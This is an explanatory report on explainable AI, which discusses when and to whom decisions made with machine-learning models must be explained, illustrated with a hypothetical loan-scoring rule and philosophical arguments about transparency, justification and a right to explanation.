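# When machine-learning decisions must be explained, in how much detail, and to whom

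## What is a black-box decision, and what counts as explaining it?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now make many decisions about people with the help of machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data. Often both the people affected and the staff who run the program can see what goes in, such as an application form or a medical record, and what comes out, but not how the program gets from one to the other. Such a system is called a black box, and a decision that rests on it is a black-box decision. The lack of visibility is called opacity. Research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, date this label to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals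 on systems that people could understand and trust.

The decision subject is the person a decision concerns, such as a loan applicant. The decision-maker is the person or organisation responsible for the decision, even when they rely mostly on a model. As Tajouri and colleagues point out, most so-called decision systems, strictly speaking, produce recommendations, which someone else can follow or ignore. The recipient of an explanation is whoever gets it, which may be the decision subject, a doctor who uses the model, a developer, an auditor or a court.

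A hypothetical lender scores loan applicants on income I and debt D, both in thousands of euros, and length of credit history H, in months. The score is I − D if H is 24 or more, and I − 2D if H is below 24. The lender grants loans at a score of 20 or more. One applicant has I = 36, D = 12 and H = 18, so her score is 36 − 2 × 12 = 12, and the lender turns her down, showing her only the refusal.

Real models are far larger than the lender's rule, which is simple so that readers can check every claim about it by hand. A system that advises doctors may take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient, according to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017).

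### Written rules and trained models

This rule does not require machine learning. A credit committee could have worked it out through discussion, and a programmer could then have coded it. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish this kind of automation from two others. Software can imitate human judgement, as when a school grades new essays with a model fitted to the grades teachers gave past ones. Software can also search records for whatever predicts an outcome, such as repayment by earlier borrowers, and the pattern it finds becomes the rule. They call this last approach predictive optimization.

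Suppose the lender took that route. It would collect the files of past borrowers, with their income, debt, credit history and whether they repaid. It would pick a type of model, which is in effect a formula with adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that changes those numbers until the formula's predictions fit the records closely. The lender would then use the fitted formula to estimate each new applicant's probability of default, and refuse anyone above a cut-off. People still make many of the choices, including which outcome to predict, which records to use and where to set the cut-off, but nobody directly sets the weight of each input.

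An applicant learns more by asking why a lender uses a rule when people chose the rule than when a model learned it from data. If a committee decided to count debt twice for people new to credit, someone on it presumably had a reason, good or bad, and can state it. But if the doubling came from training, the lender can say only that it fitted the old records better.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also see an advantage in predictive optimization, which is that it forces the decision-maker to name a target. Committees often write rules that don't serve their own aims. The three cite research on American housing authorities that put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents. Helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose, and the reasons for the ranking were hard to recover afterwards. Once a target is named, people can debate whether it is a good one. Police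 forces that want to predict crime, for example, often predict arrests instead because they have data on arrests, but many crimes never lead to one.

Software built on hand-written rules also produces errors, and can be just as hard to inspect. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from faulty software that used no machine learning. Some trained models, meanwhile, are easier to understand. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts logistic regression, a formula with one weight per input, among the interpretable models, meaning those that a person with the right training can understand directly. Large neural networks, which pass data through many layers of non-linear arithmetic, are the standard example of models that even specialists cannot understand this way.

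### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced opacity in machine learning to three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps the workings to itself, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since published code is no use to someone who cannot read it. The third is complexity. A model that optimises over a huge number of variables at once does not follow steps that match human reasoning, so even its builders may be unable to say why it produced a given result.

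The refused applicant's only obstacle is that the lender keeps its rule secret, and two lines in a letter would remove it. If the lender instead posted its source code on a website, her obstacle would be a lack of technical knowledge, and a friend who programs could help. If it replaced the rule with a large neural network, neither disclosure nor the friend would help her much. The lender would have to switch to a simpler model or find a way to explain the decision without following every step inside the network.

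In real cases, these sources occur together. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate its schoolteachers, and used the results in deciding whom to fire. The model was both complex and proprietary, and, as Vredenburgh recounts in *The Right to Explanation*, teachers could find nobody who could tell them why they had lost their jobs. Publishing the model would have solved only part of the problem, because the model would still have been complex.

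Opacity is also relative to a person, which the term "black box" tends to hide. (Some researchers also doubt that the inside of the box is the right place to look.) *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. In shallow opacity, only the people affected lack it, because the bank could find out the reasons but does not pass them on. In standard black-box opacity, the analysts do not know the reasons either. In deep opacity, the analysts could not know what the system might do, however hard they tried. By this measure, the lender's rule is shallowly opaque. The line between standard and deep opacity is not sharp, because Müller also describes the standard kind as partly a limit on what experts can find out even after research. The classification is still useful for assigning blame, because it separates a bank that withholds its reasons from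 one that has none to give, though the second bank did choose to use the model.

### Explanation, transparency and justification

An explanation here means an account of why particular inputs led to a particular decision, in terms its recipient can understand. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that it should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the result. They accept an answer to any of three questions: (1) what the main factors were, (2) whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and (3) why two similar-looking cases came out differently, or two different-looking cases came out the same.

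Transparency is access to information about a system, which may or may not lead to understanding. A lender can hand over its code, documentation and training data without explaining anything. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that explanation is also possible without much transparency. Nobody asks a human official for a record of the signals between their neurons, and a model's user need not trace every bit through the machine, because varying the inputs and watching the output can be enough. Some work on transparency deliberately leaves understanding out. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), for instance, models which information each role in an organisation can access and treats the recipient's capacity to understand it as a separate matter.

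Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which tells someone what actually happened in the decision process, from a justification, which offers reasons for finding the outcome acceptable. A justification may also defend the rule behind the decision. The lender might write to the applicant, "Your credit history is shorter than 24 months, so we subtracted your debt twice. That left a score of 12, and we require 20." This explanation is true and nearly complete, but she can still reply that she sees no reason why a short history should double a debt. To answer her, the lender would need evidence that borrowers with short histories default more often at the same level of debt, and probably also an argument that the rule is lawful and doesn't mainly affect, say, recent immigrants.

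A lender can also have a justification for using a model without an explanation of its decisions. If a neural network predicts default better than any alternative, that track record is a reason to use it, even if nobody can explain why any particular applicant was refused.

Everyday language blurs these distinctions. Müller notes that someone who asks "why?" after a credit-card refusal wants reasons and not only causes. Vredenburgh uses the word "explanation" for both, but distinguishes causal from normative explanations. If Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is a causal explanation, but it was not a reason she acted on. A normative explanation cites considerations that count in favour of what someone did, which this report calls a justification.

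Scholars disagree about whether a justification should cover a model as a whole or each decision it makes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves the term for the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it might affect. It separates epistemic justification, which concerns whether the output is reliable, from moral justification, which concerns fairness, legitimacy and people's welfare, and holds that an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail on the moral side too. Others want reasons for the individual decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people gain more from understanding why a decision is correct than from seeing how the algorithm works inside. Górski reaches a similar conclusion about European credit law, because a technical account without a legal justification does not protect borrowers in practice. The loan example suggests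 that neither level can replace the other. The lender may have an excellent rule but a wrong figure for this applicant's credit history, in which case reasons for the rule do not justify the decision about her.

Tajouri and colleagues judge a justification by whether it wins the recipient's reasoned acceptance. That acceptance is worth having, but it doesn't show that the decision was right, because a well-written letter could satisfy an applicant whom the lender has wronged.

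Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global, or whole-model, explanation covers how the model behaves in general. The lender's two-line rule is a complete whole-model explanation, but almost no real model can be explained so completely. Developers more often report averages, such as how strongly each input affects results across thousands of cases, and these can be misleading about an individual. For example, credit history matters in the lender's rule, but it makes no difference for an applicant with no debt, because I − D and I − 2D are then equal.

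### Creel's three kinds of transparency

The demand to "open the black box" is ambiguous, even for experts. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and focuses on the opacity that skilled users face in scientific computing. Creel distinguishes functional, structural and run transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Climate models can lack it even though people wrote every line of their code. Over time, scientists join sub-models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers add local fixes that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. After enough of these fixes, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm described in its documentation. For the lender, functional transparency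 means knowing the two formulas and the threshold of 20.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, implemented the same calculation with two standard cosmology packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that the field had not known about. In the lender's case, a programmer might have typed "more than 24" where the policy has "24 or more". Applicants with exactly 24 months of history would then get the wrong formula, and reading the policy would not reveal the error.

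Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes' electronics and corrupt their measurements even when the algorithm and the code are correct. Creel also gives an example closer to lending, the scores some courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, which may draw on the number of past arrests. If police arrest people of one race more readily for the same conduct, the data will be skewed, and a defendant could study the algorithm and the code without finding the skew. Similarly, if a credit bureau had lost the first year of the applicant's records, her true H would be 30 and the refusal would be a mistake, even though nothing was wrong with the rule or the program.

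Creel's main claim is that having one of these kinds of knowledge does not guarantee having another. For example, an engineer with the input and a neural network's weights can in principle trace every artificial neuron's response, and so knows, in a sense, how the code produces its result. The engineer may still have no idea what general rule the network follows. A doctor who wants to know why the system suggests flu would find a full trace useless and a short list of the symptoms that weighed most more helpful, but that list would not help anyone find a faulty chip. Vredenburgh, writing about people subject to institutions, opts for functional transparency in the form of high-level rules. Such rules would serve the applicant well if her complaint is about the doubling of debt, but they would not reveal the missing year.

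### Fairness, accountability and transparency

These three words often appear together, and for some years they named a leading research conference on the subject. Transparency, as defined above, is access to information, and an explanation can serve it by helping the recipient understand that information.

Two definitions of fairness that apply to individual decisions are that a decision-maker should treat like cases alike and that it should have good reasons for its criteria. Both come from Creel's work on arbitrariness with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss. A coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes may be consistent but is still arbitrary. An explanation can reveal an arbitrary criterion like this, or a forbidden one such as race. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that some discrimination is visible only when someone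 compares outcomes across many people.

Accountability means that a decision-maker must answer for a decision and may face sanctions if the answer is inadequate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that people need to know the reasons for a decision, its components and their weights to judge the answer. An explanation can supply some of this information. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list explanation as one tool for accountability, alongside statistical evidence about a system's overall performance and, in rare cases, mathematical proof that a procedure such as a lottery follows its stated rules. The refused applicant could check the lender's figure for her credit history from a one-sentence explanation, but she would need data on other applicants to learn whether the lender turns down people like her more often than others who are equally likely to repay.

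## When does a decision call for an explanation?

Suppose the lender adds one sentence to its refusal: "Your credit history is 18 months long, and we subtract debt twice when it is below 24." The applicant can check the figure and find out if the credit bureau has lost a year of her records. If the figure is right, she can change what she does to get the loan. She could wait six months, when her score would be 36 − 12 = 24, which is enough. She could also pay off 4,000 euros of debt, which would bring her score to 36 − 2 × 8 = 20, also enough. She can also look for unfairness, such as a factor the lender should not use.

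A loan officer who sees the model's recommendation before anyone writes to the applicant can also use an explanation to decide whether to rely on it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, treats this as the main ethical purpose of explanation. People who know what led to an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. Robbins calls this "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, and concludes that the explanation should go first to the person using the system. An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her usually can't tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins seems right about who can judge the reasons, but the applicant may be the only person who would notice a wrong figure.

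### What explanations cost

A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but would also see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use this example to show why the medical profession expects new graduates, but not experienced doctors, to explain their decisions to senior colleagues. As a doctor's risk of error falls and their time becomes more valuable, explaining each decision stops being worth the time it takes.

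With a model, much of the expense comes before anyone asks for an explanation, because developers have to build the part that produces explanations, choose the terms it will use and store the data behind each decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a duty to explain everything could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Such a duty could also lower accuracy if developers reject a good model because nobody can reduce it to factors that people understand, or if staff choose a worse option because it is easier to defend. It is unclear how often accuracy suffers. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies that looked for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability and found no clear one.

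### Three conditions

Since nobody can explain everything, Doshi-Velez and colleagues looked at when people expect explanations from one another, and found three conditions:

1. Someone acted on the decision in a way that affects a person other than the decision-maker. People who lose their own savings on a bad investment owe nobody an account of their strategy, but an investor who loses a client's money may owe the client one.
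2. There is value in knowing whether the decision was wrong, usually because someone can compensate the victim or decide better next time. A casino gains nothing from asking a lucky roulette player to explain a bet, because it can't recover the money and the situation will not repeat itself.
3. There is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur.

A decision's inputs can give reason for suspicion, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a lender never looks at the credit report. Its outcome can too, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers. The setting can also raise suspicion. For example, company directors have opportunities to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so people may want boards to explain their decisions even when nothing looks wrong.

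The conditions come in degrees and trade off against each other. Weaker evidence of a mistake is enough to justify asking for an explanation when the harm is serious and easy to put right, and strong evidence can justify asking even when the harm is fairly minor.

A rough formula, which is not in the paper, shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability that the decision was wrong, V the value to those affected of finding that out, and C the cost of the explanation. Asking for an explanation is worthwhile when p × V is greater than C. If 3% of a lender's refusals are mistakes and correcting one is worth 2,000 euros to the applicant, explaining a refusal is worth up to 60 euros on average, assuming the explanation would reveal the mistake. For a film recommendation that might spoil an evening worth 5 euros, even a 50% chance of error justifies spending only 2.50 euros. V is zero if nobody can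 do anything about the error, however much harm it did. The formula does not account for entitlements, and some philosophers hold that people have a right to an explanation even when C exceeds p × V.

The table applies the three conditions to six typical cases. Different facts could change any of the answers.

| Decision | Effect on someone else | Value in knowing of an error | Reason to suspect one | Explanation called for? |
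|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | Serious | High: the lender can reconsider, the applicant can correct a record | Often hidden from the applicant | Yes |
| Film recommendation | Slight | Low: the viewer picks another film | Obvious once the film starts | No |
| Dismissal | Severe | High: reinstatement or compensation | Often present, since employees know their own work | Yes |
| Tumour reading | Severe | High, if there is still time to treat | A conflict with symptoms or other tests | Yes, to the doctor, unless another test settles the matter |
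| Benefit cut | Severe for people who live on the benefit | High: the agency can restore payments | A cut with no change in circumstances | Yes |
| Spam filter | Usually slight | Low: the user moves the message back | Visible to anyone who opens the junk folder | Rarely |

Spam filters make plenty of mistakes, but checking the junk folder takes less effort than reading an explanation. If the provider deleted suspected spam without telling anyone, users couldn't look there for mistakes, and someone who missed a job offer would have a much stronger claim to an explanation.

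### When nobody can see the error

The benefit cut and the refused loan are about equally serious, but the benefit claimant is better placed to suspect a mistake. She knows what she received last month and can see that nothing in her life has changed, while the loan applicant has nothing to compare her refusal with. Robbins asks how anyone will know that there is something to explain if an algorithm wrongly denies someone a loan.

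The applicant can meet almost none of the tests for suspicion. She can't call the inputs unreliable, because she doesn't know that the lender's file shows 18 months instead of the correct 30. She can't call the refusal unusual, because refusals look much alike and she never sees the other applicants' results. She could cite a general distrust of lenders, but every applicant could do the same. If she must first show a reason to suspect an error, the lender will probably never add the missing year to her file.

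Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not treat any one condition as decisive. In one of their examples, American judges must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error, without having to find the error first. The same approach would suit other serious decisions where the person affected sees neither the inputs nor anyone else's outcome. Evidence of errors across many decisions could also replace the need for suspicion about a particular one. If an audit found mistakes in 3% of a lender's refusals, each refused applicant would have some reason to ask for an explanation, even if nothing about her own case seemed odd.

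Waiting for suspicion also creates a practical problem. People can usually reconstruct their reasons later, well or badly, so a court can wait for a complaint before deciding whether an explanation is worth the trouble. Software keeps no record of its decisions unless its designers arranged for one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that designers therefore have to decide explicitly whether explanations are worth the trouble while they are building the system, before anyone complains.

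### Statistics and proofs as alternatives

The other two tools for accountability that Doshi-Velez and colleagues list, statistical evidence and mathematical proof, suit different kinds of problem.

Proofs are the best option where they are available. People trust encryption because of them, without needing an explanation or a track record. But a proof requires an exact statement of both the problem and the solution, and nobody can write one for most decisions about people, such as which tenants are deserving, because "deserving" has no formal definition.

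Statistical evidence suits problems where people can define a good outcome exactly and can tolerate some bad outcomes while they gather the data. There is a strong case for an automatic landing system that has fewer accidents than human pilots, even if no one can explain a particular landing. Statistical evidence also suits a legal regime that makes whoever causes an injury pay for it regardless of fault, because the reasons for the decision then don't matter. But statistics can't assign blame for a single decision. In lending they are also incomplete, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

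Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation for incompletely specified problems, which have unclear objectives and possibly faulty inputs. These include many of the decisions that employers, lenders and welfare agencies make.

Some philosophers would rely on track records even in high-stakes cases. Buijsman recounts A. J. London's 2019 argument that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work, and that if they choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, they will miss more diseases and order more needless tests. Buijsman replies that the final decision is what matters to patients, and a person usually makes it using the model's output. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the output of a model with 86% accuracy and could change their answers. When they disagreed with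 the model, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They scored 53.9% with its help and 55.5% without it. So a model's accuracy in testing is poor evidence of how well people will decide with it. This doesn't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman concedes that the common methods of explanation have done little to improve performance in experiments.

### Robbins's argument against explainable systems

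Many companies and public bodies have adopted the principle that AI must be explainable. Robbins thinks the requirement should apply to decisions rather than to whoever or whatever makes them. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to say why, because hitting does harm. If she suddenly starts dancing, a shrug is enough. In the same way, a refused loan needs an explanation whether a committee, a hand-written program or a neural network made the decision.

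A blanket rule would also exclude useful systems. When a bank's model flags a card payment as fraud, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so the customer makes the final decision. Another of Robbins's examples is a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and detected arrests about 30 seconds sooner. Robbins says it cannot cause harm, because at worst it misses an arrest the operator would have missed anyway. This assumes that operators keep listening as carefully as before. Robbins reports the philosopher Seumas Miller's worry that they may stop suspecting an arrest unless the program flags one, in which case the program could lead to deaths.

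Robbins's other main argument is that anyone who can use an explanation of a decision doesn't need machine learning to make it. An explanation of a loan decision is useful only if someone can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. A reviewer should reject a decision based on the applicant's height and the skin colour of the neighbours, and can approve one based on low debt relative to savings and high income relative to rent. But a reviewer who already knows which reasons are acceptable could give them to a programmer to write into ordinary software, and the lender could use that instead.

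The argument overlooks two possibilities. A lender may know that income, debt and credit history are all acceptable factors without knowing how heavily to weigh each one. It could restrict a simple model to those three inputs and learn the weights from past records. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones in advance.

The catch does hold for unfamiliar reasons. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observe that people who are told how a model works usually rely on intuition to judge whether its basis is defensible, while much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that defy intuition. If a diagnostic model gave weight to a particular eye colour, a doctor would not know whether to accept that. Robbins proposes treating the link between eye colour and the diagnosis as a hypothesis and testing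 it. If the link holds up, doctors and ordinary software can use it from then on.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that a decision calls for an explanation when people can't check the output independently. If a model labels a mole cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, so an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. No such check can show that a candidate was the best one for a job or that an applicant deserved a loan, so people have to judge those decisions by the reasons for them. Robbins thinks current explanation methods can't supply those reasons, because they translate the model's patterns into human terms and nobody can read the original patterns to check the translation. He advises avoiding black boxes wherever a decision needs reasons.

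A biopsy can check the model's decision only if the doctor orders one. If the model labels a dangerous mole harmless, the doctor may not, and the patient may learn of the error only after the cancer has spread. Robbins noted in 2019 that one such model did worse on dark skin, and argued that this was a failure of performance which no explanation would reveal. He is probably right, but the case for leaving such a model unexplained then depends on good statistics for every group of patients. His claim about translation is also too strong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a partial check, altering the inputs slightly to see whether the explanation still predicts what the model does.

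Buijsman agrees that the final decision is what needs explaining, but allows more use of opaque models. People may use one as long as they can explain the decision without referring to it. On this view, a loan officer could use a neural network to find missing documents in a file, but could not refuse a loan just because a network output "refuse".

### A higher standard for machines than for people?

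If the need for an explanation depends on the decision, then people and machines should face the same standard. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue for roughly this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but object to demanding more than people can offer. They find such demands in many proposals for explainable AI, including a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can produce "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that means delaying the use of neural networks.

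Some argue that human decision-makers can't fully explain their decisions either. A judge can say that a defendant's youth counted for more than an earlier conviction, but not how the judge's brain arrived at those weights. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing respectable ones afterwards. For example, a loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds and then find reasons in the file to approve the loan.

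Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance. Intentional-stance explanations cite beliefs and desires, such as that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she had overspent and wants to buy a house. Design-stance explanations describe how the parts of a mechanism work together. Society accepts intentional-stance explanations from people, so, they argue, it should accept the nearest equivalent from machines, such as a list of the factors that counted for and against an applicant. The strictness of the standard should depend on the stakes. They allow that stricter rules might be worthwhile if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because such rules could help get the best out of it.

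They also consider the objection that algorithms need closer scrutiny because nobody can punish them. They reply that punishment exists to correct human motives, which machines don't have. But the lender that bought the model may profit from refusing certain people, and a model that nobody can understand makes that motive easy to hide.

Ordinary people seem to apply a double standard. In three experiments, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the team thinks this happens because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, the demand for more transparency from machines rests partly on an illusion, though there may be better reasons for it.

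One reason to treat human and machine decisions differently is that giving reasons can change how a person behaves. A loan officer who tells one applicant that short credit histories are risky will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. A program that produces explanations of a model's outputs puts no such pressure on the model. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives a different reason, which is that human decisions, unlike an AI's, can be explained by the social environments of the people who make them.

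Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard in which the default standard of explanation is higher for algorithms than for humans. They describe the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned and sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because investigators needed to know that one faulty sensor could have this effect. Engineers can give this kind of explanation for software but rarely for a brain. They can also redesign software, so they bear more responsibility for what it does.

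The crash is good evidence that investigators and engineers need design explanations, but much weaker evidence of what a refused applicant needs, and Zerilli and colleagues were mostly concerned with such applicants. The two sides also agree that a decision process should be as transparent as it can reasonably be. But if machines can be more transparent than people, Günther and Kasirzadeh see that as a reason to demand more of machines, while Zerilli and colleagues doubt that the extra detail is of much use to anyone.

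Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns networks to which the intentional stance doesn't apply. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, one per pixel, that relies on a combination such as the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's, times a third, times the cube root of a fourth. No belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity, so nobody can say what the network's "reason" was. They call such a system a proper black box and say that only design explanations are available for it. But a design explanation, such as an account of layers and training data, would be nearly worthless to a loan applicant. If a lender's model were a proper black box, Robbins's advice not to use it would serve the applicant better than a stricter duty to explain it.

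## Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Suppose that explaining a loan refusal costs the lender 100 euros but is worth only 60 euros to the average refused applicant. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the lender should not explain. But if applicants have a right to an explanation, the lender must explain anyway, much as a court must hear a defendant whose guilt looks certain. A right therefore needs a stronger argument than the fact that explanations are often useful. Philosophers have offered several such arguments, but they disagree about who can demand an explanation and what it should contain.

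### Vredenburgh's argument

Vredenburgh makes the most detailed case, in *The Right to Explanation*. She takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats them as limits on people's and institutions' freedom to act as they see fit. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to something from a decision-maker if it protects a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
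2. In hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, they have a weighty interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy.
3. Opacity threatens that interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Decision-makers can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to explanations from decision-makers in such institutions.

A burden is tolerable, in this sense, if nobody could reasonably reject the policy that imposes it. Each person's complaint counts separately, so the lender can't justify the policy simply by adding up its savings across thousands of applicants.

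Informed self-advocacy is a cluster of abilities. Representation means being able to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, for instance by commenting on a proposed rule. Agency means being able to plan under the rules, as the refused applicant does if she pays off 4,000 euros of debt to reach a score of 20. Accountability means being able to get mistakes and unfairness corrected, as she does if she makes the credit bureau restore her missing year. Agency depends on accountability, because there is little point in spending six months building a credit history if the bureau may lose it and nobody will correct the mistake.

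A friend who declines to lend her money doesn't owe her any of this. Vredenburgh's argument covers institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, where some people set rules and apply them to others, and where knowledge of the rules is scattered among many officials. Courts and welfare agencies clearly qualify. Private lenders and employers can qualify too, because credit and work are so valuable that people can hardly choose to do without them. In such institutions, Vredenburgh argues, power is legitimate only if people can adapt to the rules and correct errors. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, never learns which law he is accused of breaking, so he had no way to obey it and cannot prove his innocence. Vredenburgh applies her argument to opaque bureaucracies like this one as well as to opaque models.

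The right is less about how a model works internally than the name suggests. She thinks people need the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which amounts to a justification, for the sake of representation and accountability. For example, in 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. If it had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, most people could not have given an informed answer.

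To exercise agency, people need to know the rule and what generally causes the outcomes the institution wants, such as what helps borrowers repay. Vredenburgh prefers this to a list of whatever raises a score because people can raise their scores without improving anything. For example, a university that knows a ranking counts recreational facilities may build a gym and leave its students no better off. But an applicant who needs a loan next month wants to know what the lender measures, which may not include the true causes of repayment. Stating the rule helps this applicant only if it is specific enough to show what the lender measures.

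### Would evidence do instead?

One objection to premise 4 is that someone with evidence of unfair treatment doesn't also need an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them, although he was qualified. Every application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. About eighteen months earlier, he had learned that he had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, complained of discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against workplace discrimination. Behm had enough evidence for a complaint even though no employer had given him an explanation.

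Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone else with the same red score would probably have let the matter drop. Another example is employers who check applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score has evidence, but she needs to know the employer's reasons before she can object, because she is unlikely to know what the employer took the score to show, or that it is a doubtful guide to character.

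This is convincing about credit scores. Behm's own case is less clear, because his advantage over other applicants was legal expertise. A free lawyer might have helped them more than a paragraph from each employer about why it used personality tests. An employer's stated reason, such as wanting staff who stay calm with customers, might even have reassured someone with good grounds to complain. Vredenburgh accepts part of this, since she thinks people should get free experts and advocates along with explanations. She also says the case doesn't show that employers must explain most of their hiring decisions.

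### What the right would cost

Vredenburgh recognises that simple explanations may be useless and personalised ones too expensive. She therefore asks decision-makers only for high-level rules, which free experts would help people use. Her example is Robodebt, the Australian government's automated search for overpaid benefits, which assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. A seasonal worker might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The system would credit her with 1,000 dollars in every fortnight and could demand back benefits that she was entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could spot the mistake in their own debt notices without learning how the system had processed their particular case.

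The experts would do what caseworkers used to do. When Indiana automated its checks on welfare claims, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form or signature was missing. An expert who sees many such notices can also spot patterns that no single claimant could. Vredenburgh argues that this is affordable because most of what the experts need to know is about the institution, not each case. But she gives no figures, and premise 5 seems the weakest part of the argument.

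Some models may be too complex for any simple rule to describe accurately. Vredenburgh thinks the right to an explanation forbids using such a model to impose serious harms or decide entitlements if people would be unable to learn how to satisfy the rules. If the model is used to distribute benefits, such as places in a competition, she allows vaguer explanations as long as all competitors are equally well informed. She also concedes that an explanation is of little use without an appeals process, and that a society with too few routes to a good job may do better to create more routes than to advise everyone about the existing ones.

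### Duties to the public

Vredenburgh's right to an explanation belongs to each person who is subject to a decision. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Software can concentrate such power. For example, American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to inform decisions about pretrial detention. If the head of the company that makes it told the engineers to build in one definition of fairness rather than another, the change could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions.

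Lazar holds that good results alone rarely make power permissible. Those who hold it must also follow known rules and have authority from the people they govern, and the community must be able to check that they do. He calls this the publicity requirement. To support it, he imagines a town that appoints 1,000 residents as litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up someone else's litter. Since nobody can tell a real constable from an impostor, Lazar argues, the order gives the passer-by no reason to obey, and the town has failed to give its constables any authority. Governments that use opaque software are in a similar position unless they can explain which rules they applied, what evidence they relied on and who authorised the decision.

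This duty can require both more and less than Vredenburgh's right. It applies even if no individual has a complaint, because even a wise and benign dictator wrongs everyone who had no say. But it requires only that a reasonably competent citizen could get an explanation if one were needed, not that everyone be sent one. Elected representatives can sometimes receive the explanation on everyone's behalf. For example, an army should explain its AI-assisted decisions in a secure room to the civilian politicians who oversee it, not to the enemy.

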